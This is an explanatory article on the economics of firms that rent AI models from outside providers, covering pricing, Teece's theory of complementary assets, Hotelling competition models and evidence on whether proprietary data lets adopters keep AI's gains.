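# Relying on Outside AI Providers: Who Captures the Value When a Firm Has No Proprietary Data

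## Model providers, adopters and data owners

Most companies that use artificial intelligence (AI) pay a model provider, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which trains AI models and sells access to them. These companies are adopters, and they use the model in their own offices or products. An adopter whose product is software built on someone else's model is an application company. A common claim holds that an adopter without data that its rivals lack will keep little of the value AI creates. The claim has four premises: rivals can rent the same model, private data would change the result, the provider can raise its price, and the provider can enter its customers' business.

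### From chips to customers

*Big techs' AI empire*, by Gambacorta and Shreeti, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, divides the AI supply chain into five layers: hardware, cloud computing, training data, foundation models and applications. A foundation model is a large, general model that many applications can share. When a law firm's staff review contracts with an AI assistant, for example, the firm pays an application company, which pays a model provider for the text the model processes and generates. The provider pays a cloud company for computing time, and the cloud company buys chips, mostly from Nvidia. The provider collects training data from the web, licenses it or draws it from its own users.

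Some of these layers have many more sellers than others. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief with data up to April 2026, estimates that in 2023 Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computing, and the three largest cloud companies had 74% of theirs. The number of language model developers rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, while the OECD's quality-adjusted price index fell by nearly 80%. A count of developers does not measure market share, which the OECD found hard to obtain, and it still calls the model market highly oligopolistic, meaning that a few sellers dominate it.

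Several companies sell at more than one layer, and Gambacorta and Shreeti find the big technology firms active in all five. Google, for example, runs a cloud business, trains the Gemini models and uses Gemini in its own search results. It also sells a competitor's models. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, an adopter can buy Claude models directly from Anthropic or through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and on some of those routes the cloud company sends the invoice and sets its own prices. An adopter's provider may therefore be two companies, one that made the model and one that bills for it, and the second may also sell its own model.

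### Tokens, seats and commitments

Providers sell access in three main ways. Developers usually pay per token, a fragment of text such as a short word or part of a longer one. In late 2026 Anthropic's strongest widely sold model, Claude Fable 5.2, cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Claude Haiku 5.5, for simple high-volume work, cost one-eightieth as much for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. In Anthropic's example, a one-hour coding session on Claude Opus 5.5, a model between the two, uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens and costs 58 cents, including a small charge for running time. The same session on Fable 5.2 would cost $1.08, also including running time.

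Token prices are a poor guide to what a task costs. Claude Opus 4.6 and its successor, Opus 4.7, had identical list prices of $5 and $25 per million tokens. But an earlier edition of Anthropic's *Pricing* explains that models from 4.7 onward divide text into tokens differently and produce about 30% more of them from the same text. A customer who sent the same documents to the newer model therefore paid roughly 30% more to have them read, although the model was also better. The OECD notes that AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps, use so many more tokens per task that an adopter's total bill can rise even as token prices fall.

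Firms more often buy access for office staff by the seat. OpenAI's *ChatGPT pricing* lists a standard seat for teams of 2 to 200 people at $20 a month on annual billing or $25 month by month, and a premium seat with higher usage limits at $100 or $125. A 40-person firm on standard annual seats pays $9,600 a year however much its staff use the service. The provider bears the risk of heavy use and contains it with usage limits.

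Large customers negotiate their prices, usually in return for a spending commitment. OpenAI's *Flexible pricing for the Enterprise, Edu, and Business plans* describes contracts in which the customer either buys a pool of credits shared by all its staff or pays for tokens at rates set in the contract. By default, customers with a credit pool can continue at extra cost once it is empty. Anthropic reserves "tiered incentives on committed spend" for enterprise customers who buy through its sales staff. Neither company publishes what these customers end up paying, so list prices are best read as what a small buyer pays.

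Anthropic estimates a year's sales from its recent usage-based and subscription sales. According to a Reuters Breakingviews account quoted by Willison (2026), the company calculates this "run-rate revenue" by multiplying 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 and adding 12 times a month of subscription sales. The formula assumes that customers who pay by usage will keep buying at the same pace, though a plain pay-per-token arrangement doesn't oblige them to.

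### Creating value and keeping it

Suppose that checking an invoice costs a firm $10 in staff time. A rented model does the job for $1, and the computing costs the provider 20 cents. The model creates $9.80 of value on each invoice, however the parties divide it. The value a party captures is the part it keeps as profit. The provider captures 80 cents. The firm captures $9 at first, but if its competitors rent the same model and cut their fees, it will have to cut its own, and much of the $9 will pass to its clients.

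A firm can be disappointed with AI because the software saved it little, or because the software saved a good deal and the money went to somebody else. In June 2026 Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported on a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, which concluded that "the value didn't arrive". That result could reflect either cause. The claim under test concerns only the second. Private data or a cheaper contract may not help an adopter that never gets its tools to work.

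### Teece's argument

The standard account of who profits from a new technology is Teece's (1986) *Profiting From Technological Innovation*, which asks why companies that invent something so often lose the profits to others. The revised version, *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, opens with the CAT scanner. The British company EMI developed the scanner and brought it to the United States in 1973. By 1979, when EMI's engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for it, EMI had lost the market. The scanner was far more complicated than the equipment hospitals were used to, so buyers needed training and servicing that EMI could not supply. General Electric and a smaller firm, Technicare, could supply both. They already sold medical equipment and had a reputation for servicing it well, and once they could take a scanner apart they could copy its essential features. EMI kept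 collecting royalties, but most of the profit went to other companies.

Teece explains cases like this with two ideas, appropriability and complementary assets. Appropriability is how well an innovator can stop others from copying. It is tight for the Coca-Cola syrup formula, which the company can keep secret, and loose for the simplex algorithm, a mathematical method anyone can read and use. Complementary assets are the other things a firm needs to make money from the innovation, such as factories, distribution, servicing or a trusted name.

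An innovator whose product is hard to copy has time to build or hire whatever it lacks. If copying is easy, several firms soon offer much the same thing, and customers choose among them on other grounds. Generic assets, such as the ordinary equipment used to make running shoes, give no firm an edge because any competitor can get them. Other assets are harder to get because they fit one particular innovation. Mazda's rotary engine and the specialized repair shops that serviced it, for example, depended on each other. Whoever owns such a scarce asset can set terms. In the extreme case, where one group of firms completely controls the asset and anyone can copy the invention, Teece allows that all of the profit could go to the asset's owners.

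He adds that complementary assets matter little while designs are still competing, because nobody yet knows which design to build a factory for. They become decisive once the market has settled on a design and firms compete on price.

For an adopter, the innovation is a new way of doing its work with a rented model. A competitor can copy much of that by opening an account with the same provider, so appropriability is very loose. Under Teece's framework, the next step is to identify what else the work needs that is scarce. In the claim under test, this is private data, which qualifies if it improves results and rivals cannot get it cheaply. A customer list or a licence to practise would also qualify. The model is itself a complementary asset for the adopter. If many providers sell good substitutes, it is a generic asset, and the adopter has little to fear from any single provider.

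### Teece applied to generative AI

Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, apply the same reasoning one layer further up, to the providers. Writing in 2024, they expected neither patents nor secrecy to keep capable newcomers out of the model business for good. Their evidence includes the leak of Meta's Llama model in March 2023, after which outside developers produced a string of improved versions within a month. (Elsewhere in the paper they judge that the pioneers enjoy fairly tight protection for now, through unpublished methods and craft knowledge, and expect it to weaken as engineers change jobs. The two statements fit together only if the protection is temporary.)

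They argued that control of six complementary assets would keep newcomers out: computing capacity, the means to run models for millions of users, safety and governance procedures, influence over the benchmarks buyers use to compare models, large stores of non-public training data, and the feedback that comes from having many users. They predicted a concentrated market for models, with start-ups confined to the application layer and dependent on model providers, much as app developers depend on the owners of smartphone systems. They thought the best hope of avoiding this was for a "rogue" technology giant to give its models away for its own reasons, and they had Meta in mind.

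Two years later, the prediction has proved about half right. Chips and cloud computing are as concentrated as feared, but the market for models has been more competitive. The OECD tracks which developers offer the best performance at a given price. Over three years their number rose from two to eight, and a developer typically stayed in the group for only a few months. This price competition is good for adopters, but it does not contradict the paper's deeper worry about what happens if competition for the lead ends and two or three firms hold the computing capacity.

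Azoulay and colleagues are less pessimistic about the application layer, but they leave regulators with questions that would worry any application company: how much a provider may charge developers whose products run on its model, and whether it may use the data those developers use to adapt the model.

### Four kinds of firm

Firms in this market differ in whether they own useful data that their rivals lack and in whether they rent or control their model. A firm controls a model if it can run the model and decide when to change it without anyone's permission. It can gain that control by training a model from scratch or by downloading and adapting an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public.

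| | Rents its model | Controls a model |
|---|---|---|
| **Owns data that rivals lack** | Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel Legal, as rebuilt in March 2026 | Stripe's payments model |
| **Owns no such data** | OpenRouter | DeepMind's AlphaFold |

Thomson Reuters (2026) announced in March that it had rebuilt CoCounsel Legal, its assistant for lawyers, around software from Anthropic. The product uses Claude for reasoning and draws its content from Thomson Reuters's private legal databases, Westlaw and Practical Law. Stripe, which processes payments for online businesses, controls both the model and the data. In 2025 it announced a model trained on tens of billions of transactions.

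A firm can control a first-rate model without private data. For example, Google's laboratory DeepMind trained AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, on the Protein Data Bank, a publicly funded catalogue. Azoulay and colleagues note that academic researchers quickly followed with a comparable model, RoseTTAFold, as one would expect when the data is open to everyone.

The example in the remaining box is OpenRouter, a New York start-up. According to Sacra, which researches private companies, it sends each developer's task to the most cost-effective of more than 400 models from many providers. OpenRouter fits the box imperfectly because its record of which models developers choose for which jobs could become valuable data, but its business began with other companies' models and the ability to switch between them.

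The boxes in the table describe products better than companies. Thomson Reuters (2026) launched its own model, Thomson, in August 2026. According to LawNext's *Thomson Reuters launches Thomson, its own proprietary LLM* (2026), the company started from an open model, most recently Qwen 3.5 from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it further on its own legal, tax and news content. Global Legal Post's *Thomson Reuters launches first proprietary LLM to take on legal AI startups* puts the cost at $40 million. SiliconANGLE's *Thomson Reuters launches proprietary AI model for legal work* (2026) reports that Thomson is the default for only one high-volume feature of CoCounsel, and that outside models still do other work. CoCounsel therefore belongs in both columns of the table.

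### Two conditions that people run together

Having no proprietary data and being dependent on a vendor are separate conditions, though they are often mentioned together as if one led to the other. A firm is dependent on a vendor when it would lose a lot if the vendor raised prices, worsened the service or cut it off. That depends on how costly it would be to switch.

A company rich in data can still depend on an outside AI provider. Thomson Reuters owns legal content that its competitors cannot reproduce. In a February 2026 press release, it described itself as "not dependent on a single vendor" and named five technology companies it worked with (Thomson Reuters, 2026). Within weeks, it had rebuilt its main legal assistant around one vendor's software. How much it would have cost to undo that work is not public. Thomson Reuters' *Why we built Thomson LLM* gives as a reason for the new model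 that the company did not want to rely on "what a third party chooses to build next". The $40 million spent on the model suggests that owning the data had not removed that concern.

The reverse case, a firm that depends little on its provider but has no significant private data, is more common and gets less attention. A small marketing agency that pays monthly for chat seats can move its staff to another provider at the next renewal, but every other agency in town can buy the same seats. A better contract with its provider would not solve that problem, just as owning the best legal archive does not stop a provider from raising its price.

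## When every competitor can rent the same model

If rivals can rent the same model, as the claim's first premise assumes, much of the saving should pass to customers, as in the invoice example. How much customers get, and what happens to the firm's existing profit, depend on how the firms compete. A simple economic model with two competitors is enough to work out both.

### Two firms on a street

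Harold Hotelling's 1929 model of competition places two firms, A and B, at opposite ends of a street. Customers are spread evenly along it, and each buys one unit from A or B. A customer's position on the street can represent any reason to prefer one firm, such as location, habit or a taste for its style of work. Crossing the whole street costs a customer t. Here t is $30, so someone who lives next door to A will buy from B only if B is at least $30 cheaper.

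Machado, in *Hotelling Model*, a set of lecture slides, derives the prices for two firms with equal costs, and the same steps work when costs differ. Let A charge p and have a unit cost of a, and let B charge q and have a unit cost of b. A customer who lives a fraction x of the way from A to B pays p + tx in all to buy from A, and q + t(1 − x) to buy from B. The customer who has no preference lives where these totals are equal:

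x = 1/2 + (q − p)/2t

Everyone closer to A buys from A, so x is also A's share of the market.

If A raises its price by a dollar, it earns a dollar more from each customer it keeps, which is x in total. It also loses 1/2t of the market, and each lost customer was worth p − a. A has no reason to change its price once the gain and the loss balance, which happens when p − a = 2tx. The same reasoning for B gives q − b = 2t(1 − x). Putting both into the equation for x leaves

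x = 1/2 + (b − a)/6t

A's profit is its margin times its share, which comes to (t + (b − a)/3)²/2t. This is profit per customer in the whole market, including those who buy from B. The two costs affect it only through their difference.

Suppose each firm spends $100 to serve a customer and charges $130. Each serves half the street and earns t/2, or $15. A rented model then cuts the cost of serving a customer by $30. If both firms rent it, both prices fall to $100. Each firm still makes $30 on half the customers, so its profit is still $15, and customers receive the entire saving.

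If only A has the tool, b − a is 30 and A earns (t + 10)²/2t, or $26.70. It charges $110 and serves two-thirds of the street. B has to cut its price to $120 to keep the remaining third, and its profit falls to (t − 10)²/2t, or $6.70. Customers still gain, since both prices have dropped. Most of A's extra $11.70 comes from B's lost profit, because combined profit rises by only $3.30.

A firm can be right to buy a tool that never raises its profit. In this example, once A has the tool, B earns $6.70 without it and $15 with it. A manager at B who compares this year's $15 with last year's $15 will conclude that the tool was worthless, even though B would have earned $8.30 less without it.

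### A fee that everyone pays

Suppose the provider now charges $15 for each customer served instead of offering the tool for free (the amount depends on the provider's own competitors). If both firms pay, each has a unit cost of $85, charges $115 and still earns $15. Customers pay the whole fee because, in this model, pass-through (the share of a cost change that ends up in customers' prices) is complete for a cost that both firms bear.

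Now suppose only A pays the fee, because B runs an open-weight model at negligible cost. A raises its price by $10, which covers only two-thirds of the fee, and still loses customers to B. A's profit falls to $10.40, while B's rises to $20.40.

| | A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm has the tool | $130 | $130 | $15.00 | $15.00 |
| Both have it free | $100 | $100 | $15.00 | $15.00 |
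| Only A has it, free | $110 | $120 | $26.70 | $6.70 |
| Both have it and pay $15 | $115 | $115 | $15.00 | $15.00 |
| Both have it, only A pays $15 | $110 | $105 | $10.40 | $20.40 |

Dependence on a provider therefore hurts a firm most when its rivals are not dependent or get better terms. A high fee that everybody pays harms an adopter less than a modest discount that only its rival gets. If A pays $15 and B negotiates a price of $6, A earns about $12.20 and B about $18.20. Because providers keep negotiated prices private, a small adopter may not know how much more it pays than its rivals.

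The same logic applies to the choice of provider. If every accountancy firm in a town rents from one provider and that provider doubles its price, their clients will pay most of the increase. A firm that had moved to another provider would avoid the increase and gain as its rivals raised their fees. But if its new provider were the one to raise prices, it would be the only firm facing the increase, and it would lose much as A does in the last row of the table.

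All this holds for fees that rise with the number of customers, as token charges roughly do. A flat charge, such as the cost of connecting the tool to a firm's records, doesn't rise with each extra customer, so firms can't pass it on in their prices. Suppose the tool saves $30 on each customer and has a flat cost equal to $5 per customer in the market. Both firms will still buy it, because a firm that went without while its rival had the tool would make a profit of only $6.70 per customer in the market. Each ends up with $10 instead of $15.

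### Where the result breaks down

The two-firm result holds only if every customer buys whatever the price, which Machado calls a covered market. In the example, the customer halfway along the street pays $130 and is $15 worse off because of the distance, so the service must be worth at least $145 to everyone. Suppose it's worth only $120 and still costs $100 to provide. Each firm then charges $110 and serves the nearest third of the street, and people in the middle go without. If both firms cut their costs by $5, prices fall by $2.50, some of those people start to buy, and each firm's profit rises from $3.30 to $5.20. If both pay a new $5 fee instead, each firm's profit falls to $1.90. Lower costs and new fees therefore change firms' profits much more when price keeps many customers away, as it may with a lawyer's advice on a tenancy, than when nearly everyone already buys, as with company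 accounts.

New competitors push markups down. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe a version in which n firms are spaced around a circle, each pays a fixed cost f to enter, and new firms keep entering until the extra profit is gone. The markup is then t/n, and the number of firms is the square root of t/f. With t at $30 and a fixed cost of $1.20 per customer in the market, there is room for five firms, each with a markup of $6. If AI cuts the fixed cost to 30 cents, there is room for ten, and the markup halves to $3. The $15 in the two-firm market survived partly because no other firm could enter.

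Even without entry, the firms' profit depends on t, and a shared tool could reduce t. If two design studios use the same model and their work starts to look alike, customers have less reason to prefer either one. If t fell from $30 to $20, each studio's profit would fall from $15 to $10, no matter how much both had saved. Colombo and Lambertini find a related effect in a Hotelling model where firms choose their own positions. Under some conditions, cost-cutting research leads firms to make their products more alike, and they earn less.

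*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AI. It models one provider and two competing firms that fine-tune the provider's model, meaning they train it further on their own specialised data. As computing gets cheaper in this model, customers and the provider always gain, but the two firms' profits may fall. A possible reason, from earlier research the paper cites, is that falling technology costs can intensify competition over quality. The result is theoretical and assumes a single provider, whereas adopters in 2026 have more than one to choose from. Still, it suggests that a lower AI price may not be good news for adopters as a group.

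A firm that gets its tools working first earns the $26.70 until its rival catches up. In a market of 1,000 customers who buy once a year, a year's lead is worth about $11,700 in extra profit, and a month's lead is worth less than $1,000. A year's lead has to come from something that takes longer than opening an account, such as reorganising the work around the tool.

### More code, slightly more software

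The model assumes that the tool cuts costs. Software is a good place to check this, since programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records of their work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one in the same week a year earlier. Current non-users would have been a poor comparison because some were probably using AI privately.

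Developers with a tool that completes lines as they type made about 40% more commits, which are saved batches of code changes. The increase was 140% when they also had agents that write code alongside them, and 180% when agents that work alone were added. The full set of tools had smaller effects on measures closer to a finished product, raising the number of projects a developer worked on by 50% and the number of software releases by 30%.

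Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to the work that people still do between writing code and releasing it, such as reviewing and testing. They fitted a model of the production process and found that AI output and human effort are poor substitutes at each stage, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. (At zero, the two could only be used in fixed proportions.) By their estimates, even an unlimited supply of code would raise the output of the next stage by at most about 59%.

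They then looked at four software marketplaces. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 by April 2026. New Chrome extensions also increased sharply, new Android apps recovered modestly after a long decline, and SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed little change. But on the three stores with usage data, each month's new releases got no more total use in their first three months than earlier releases had. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

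This evidence fits the street model better than the version with unserved customers, since cheaper production brought in many more sellers but no visible increase in buying. It fits the circle model less well, because every newcomer in that model takes an equal share of the market, while most new apps found almost no users and so probably took little from established ones. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the new apps were worse or users had no attention to spare.

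The study has no data on prices or profits, so it can't show who kept the gains. It suggests that much of the apparent gain in software never becomes a product, which leaves less for competition to take away. The data also leave out private code and software built for companies' own use, and cover barely a year of the newer agents. The comparison is observational, but two checks support it. Developers who took up a paid GitHub plan without AI features showed no lasting increase in commits, and those who adopted Docker, a non-AI tool, showed a 23% increase.

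### Profit margins in the S&P 500

Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, tested whether a firm's net profit margin, or profit as a share of revenue, moved with its adoption of AI. They collected the passages about AI in the annual reports of 510 large American companies from 2016 to 2025. A language model then scored each company's adoption in each year from 1 (no sign of use) to 5 (AI at the core of the business). In 2025, 11% of firms scored 5 and another 10% scored 4. The test allowed for lasting differences between firms and for events that affected all of them in a given year.

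Outside the technology sector, firms at the pilot stage (a score of 3) had margins 2.7 percentage points lower than when they didn't use AI, while those with a score of 5 had margins 12.6 points higher. Yu and colleagues call this a J-curve, in which firms pay for the change before they benefit from it. Technology firms with a score of 5 had margins about 5 points higher. When the researchers also controlled for events within each sector, the early dip was no longer statistically significant. The gain for firms with a score of 5 remained, at 15 points outside technology and 2.6 points within it.

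A gain of 12 to 15 points would be extraordinary, and there are good reasons to doubt that AI caused it. Only 19 companies outside technology had reached the top score of 5, and the sample includes at least one firm-year with a loss of more than eight times revenue. A few years like that can move an average of 19 firms. The definition of a 5 also describes AI as a core part of the firm's "strategy and financial performance", so a company that credits AI for a good year is more likely to get one. Yu and colleagues warn that profitable firms may be better able to afford AI, and they claim no causal effect.

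The measure also makes the first premise harder to test. In the two-firm example, a cost cut that both firms get lowers prices from $130 to $100 but leaves each firm's profit at $15. The profit margin therefore rises from 23% to 30%, even though customers receive the entire saving. Comparing dollar profits between direct competitors would be a better test.

Yu and colleagues found no gain at the top of the scale in revenue per employee, their measure of productivity. That result is just as hard to interpret, because if staff serve more customers at lower prices, revenue per employee can stay flat while the work gets much more efficient.

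Neither study separates rented from owned AI. Demirer and colleagues studied GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, all of which developers get from outside companies, so they have no comparison group that uses its own model. Yu and colleagues score both kinds of firm on the same scale. Alphabet and Meta, which train their own models, get a 5, but a company that rents all its AI can get a 5 too. They suggest that most firms buy AI as a service, because adoption showed no clear link with capital spending, but they don't observe which firms do.

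## Proprietary data as an advantage

In the two-firm example, A earned more only while B lacked the tool. The claim's second premise is that private data could restore that advantage once both firms rent the same model, but much of the data that companies call proprietary can't.

### Three tests

Data counts as proprietary here if it is exclusive, effective and durable. Rivals can't get exclusive data, or an equally good substitute, at a reasonable cost. Effective data changes results enough for customers or accountants to notice. Durable data stays useful long enough to repay the cost of collecting it. These tests condense a longer list of questions by the economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright. *Is knowledge power?*, their article for the consultancy Oxera, examines when learning from customers' data gives a firm an advantage. One of their examples is self-driving systems, which become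 more accurate with use and testing.

Keeping data secret isn't enough to make it exclusive. Lambrecht and Tucker (2017) point out that data is non-rival, meaning that one firm can use it without leaving less for others, and that producing more costs almost nothing. A shop can keep its sales records secret, but the same shoppers leave similar data in other shops.

Customer chat logs usually give a company little advantage because its competitors have similar ones. A telephone company's support chats are private, but its rivals' chats are full of the same questions about bills and lost signal. Having more logs may not help much either. Suppose a rented model settles 70% of chats without any examples, 78% with 5,000 past chats to draw on and 79% with 500,000. A company with a hundred times as many logs as its rival then leads by one percentage point. The logs are still worth using, since a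 company that ignored them would stay at 70%.

A law publisher's annotations can give it an advantage that copyright protects. Thomson Reuters's Westlaw attaches headnotes to court decisions. Its editors write these short statements of each point of law to precise guidelines. A start-up, ROSS Intelligence, used the headnotes to train a competing research tool, and in September 2026 a US federal appeals court ruled against it. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), Judge Montgomery-Reeves wrote that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that ROSS's use of them was not fair because it aspired to compete directly.

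Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) says in its full title that the court "gets merger wrong". Under the merger doctrine, copyright doesn't protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. If the critics won that argument, rivals could copy many headnotes freely. Even now, the ruling protects only the publisher's wording. The court decisions are public, so a competitor with enough lawyers can write its own annotations, as LexisNexis has done. The headnotes therefore protect Thomson Reuters much better from a small newcomer than from LexisNexis. They are durable, because a point of law can stand for decades.

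Organised data from public filings used to be exclusive because organising it took a lot of work. Suppose a newcomer wants to turn the annual reports of 5,000 companies into tables, and each report has 100,000 tokens and yields 2,000 tokens of figures. At late-2026 prices, the job costs about $55 on Claude Haiku 5.5 or $4,400 on Claude Fable 5.2. Checking the figures would cost more, but the newcomer could catch up in weeks. The established company may keep its customers because they trust its tables, but its advantage would then be its reputation rather than its data.

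A start-up's usage records are the hardest proprietary data to assess. Suppose the start-up sells a coding assistant and records which suggestions programmers accept. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) argues that competitors can't buy or easily replicate such data when model providers hold it, because it comes only from serving customers. But a rich competitor can buy the company instead. The paper reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, obtained developers' usage data from the coding tool Cursor through its recent acquisitions. A start-up with 300 customers may also learn little that its provider hasn't learned from millions, and a list of a 2025 model's mistakes is of little use with a 2026 model. Knowledge about the customers themselves, such as how each one likes its code reviewed, stays useful longer.

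### How data reaches a rented model

Good data, such as an insurer's 20 years of claims files, can improve a model only if the model has access to it. How the firm provides that access affects who holds the improvement.

The simplest way for a firm to use its own data with an outside model is to include the data in the question. For example, a claims handler pastes in a policy and a repair estimate and asks whether the policy covers the damage. Answering doesn't change the model's parameters, the numbers set in training, so each new question has to include the documents again. A 40,000-token policy costs 32 cents each time on Claude Fable 5.2. Only the documents and the wording of the instructions improved the answer, and the insurer keeps both and can send them to another provider at any time.

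Twenty years of files are too many to paste into a prompt, so larger collections need retrieval. Software splits the files into passages and runs each through an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a handler asks a question, the software converts it the same way, finds the closest passages and sends them to the language model with the question. The insurer keeps the files, and also the lists if it stores them itself. But lists from different embedding models aren't comparable, so switching embedding models means converting every file again.

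In fine-tuning, staff prepare examples that each pair a claim with the decision an expert would make, and the provider trains its model further on them. Qian and colleagues explain that because providers keep their parameters secret, the firm uploads its data to the provider, which hosts the tuned model and charges for each use. The insurer keeps its examples, but it has to tune again if it leaves or the provider retires the underlying model.

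A firm that switches models can reuse its fine-tuning examples, and preparing them is a large part of the work of fine-tuning. Qian and colleagues cite a report that Thomson Reuters spent 4,000 hours preparing 30,000 legal questions for fine-tuning, or eight minutes each. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) notes that published configurations and adaptation tools can let a firm reuse parts of its data processing and testing when it switches. A firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own machines also keeps the tuned model.

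Private tests help a firm choose between models. The insurer sets aside 500 old claims whose correct outcomes it knows and runs every new model on them. If an expensive model gets 455 right and a cheap one gets 450, the gap could easily be chance, and the insurer can choose the cheaper model. It keeps the whole benefit, which grows as more models come on the market. It should keep the test answers away from providers, because a model trained on them would score well even if it handled other claims badly.

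Using the model also creates new data, since handlers accept, correct or discard its drafts. If they work in the provider's chat application, the provider has their corrections too. If they work in the insurer's own software, a provider that sells only access to the model receives the request and returns the draft, but only the insurer finds out whether the customer later sued. That outcome is probably the most valuable part of the record for judging claims decisions.

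### When both firms have data

Even data that reaches the model may not raise a firm's profit if its rival has data too. The model by Qian and colleagues, with its single provider and two firms that fine-tune on their own data, shows how. A firm's quality is

q = α + V

where α is the quality of the provider's general model and V is the amount of data the firm uses, in units that each raise quality by one. The provider moves first and sets two prices, one for each unit of fine-tuning data and one for each use of the finished model. The firms then choose how much data to use, see each other's quality and set their own prices. Customers respond to each firm's price and quality and to the gaps between the two firms. The firms' cost of preparing data and the provider's cost of computing both rise with the square of V.

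When computing gets cheaper, the provider charges less for fine-tuning. Each firm then uses more data to win customers from the other, but neither gets ahead because both do it. Their products improve and sell more, but each firm pays more to prepare its data and may pay more in fine-tuning fees. The provider's costs fall, and it earns more because the better products are used more.

This worked example uses the paper's formulas, with a strength of 1 for price competition, a strength of 2 for quality competition and a cost coefficient of 1.5 for data preparation. The figures below are scaled so that each firm earns $100 if fine-tuning is too expensive for anyone to use.

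| Cost of computing for fine-tuning | Firm's earnings before data costs | Firm's data costs | Firm's profit | Provider's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too high for anyone to fine-tune | $100 | $0 | $100 | $600 |
| High (coefficient of 4) | $132 | $48 | $84 | $689 |
| Half as high (coefficient of 2) | $149 | $68 | $81 | $733 |
| Zero | $206 | $120 | $86 | $860 |

When the cost of computing halves, the price of fine-tuning falls by 19%, but each firm uses 49% more data, so its data costs rise by about $20 while its earnings rise by only $17. Qian and colleagues show that cheaper computing lowers the firms' profits as long as its cost is above a certain threshold, because the firms then use so little data that a lower price saves them almost nothing. Below the threshold, profits rise again, but in this example they never get back to $100, even when computing is free. The provider may also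 raise its charge for each use as demand grows, though it does not do so here.

Data gives a firm an advantage when its rival has none. If only one firm has suitable data, and the provider's prices stay the same as in the case with a computing coefficient of 2, that firm earns $136 and its rival earns $49. When both have data, each earns $81. In the original model, each firm's data is private in that the other cannot see it, but neither firm gains an advantage because both have the same amount.

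The model probably overstates the race. It treats the millionth example as just as useful as the first, but real gains tend to flatten, which would give the firms a reason to stop sooner. Its finding on quality competition may matter more to adopters. The more strongly customers respond to differences in quality, the less the two firms earn and the more the provider earns. If so, reliable public comparisons of AI products would help customers and the provider, but not the firms that sell those products.

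### What investors expected

Share prices provide some evidence that data helps firms. In *Generative AI and Firm Values*, which they have since revised, Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023) studied the stock market after OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. They had a language model score each of the 19,265 tasks that make up 923 occupations. A task scored 1 if ChatGPT could halve the time it took without loss of quality, 0.5 if that would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's exposure was the average score of its tasks, which ranged from 0.96 for telemarketers to 0 for stonemasons. They then used public career profiles to calculate each company's exposure from the occupations it employed. The average was 0.35 across the 2,518 listed companies in the main sample.

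Eisfeldt and colleagues sorted the companies into five groups by exposure and tracked their share returns on the release day and over the next ten trading days. The most exposed group outperformed the least exposed by 0.45% a day, or about 5% in total. Adjusting for standard risk factors reduced the gap to 0.35% a day, and leaving out technology companies barely changed it. A gap also remained between companies in the same industry, and it did not reverse in the following three months.

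Eisfeldt and colleagues measured companies' data in two ways. A language model read the business description in each company's annual report and rated the evidence of useful data from 0 to 3. The other measure was the share of staff in jobs that involve managing data. In their spring 2025 results, exposure to AI alone had no detectable link with returns once they allowed for data. Exposure combined with more data was linked to higher returns under both measures. Data alone did not help, and companies with plenty of data but little work for AI to do may have fared slightly worse.

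Eisfeldt and colleagues argue that data tends to be specific to the company that holds it, so new entrants are less likely to compete the gains away. That may be true of new entrants, but the results are weaker evidence about established rivals, because both measures record how much data a company handles, not whether its competitors have similar data. Two large banks could both score highly and might be in the same position as the two firms above that each earn $81.

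The returns also reflect what investors expected in December 2022, when hardly any company had used the technology. Gross profits then rose more at exposed companies through the third quarter of 2024, which partly supports those expectations. But that comparison is based on exposure, so it doesn't show whether proprietary data made the difference.

### Better models and the worth of data

BloombergGPT is the best-known warning for data owners. In March 2023 the financial information company Bloomberg described this 50-billion-parameter model, which it had trained from scratch on 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion of general text. Within months, Xianzhi Li and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's general models in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023). GPT-4 did better on most of the shared tests. On questions about figures in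 company reports, BloombergGPT got about 43% right and GPT-4 got more than two-thirds right. BloombergGPT was still better at identifying the names of people, places and organisations.

BloombergGPT was a poor test of whether better models make private data worthless. Most of the financial text it was trained on came from the web, and Bloomberg had written only about 5 billion tokens of it. GPT-4 had learned to read financial language from other sources. No general model can learn from public text what medicine a particular patient took this morning or what a particular factory has in stock, and a better model can do more with such facts when a firm supplies them.

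Stripe's payments model is more recent evidence that better models can make private data more valuable. Stripe already used its payment records to catch criminals who test stolen card numbers with small purchases. In 2025 it said its new model had raised the share of these attacks it caught on large businesses from 59% to 97%. Much of the gain probably came from a better way of learning from such records.

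For some tasks, Thomson Reuters's private content seems to have justified spending $40 million on extra training for its own model, Thomson, but general models that draw on the same legal databases still handle other tasks.

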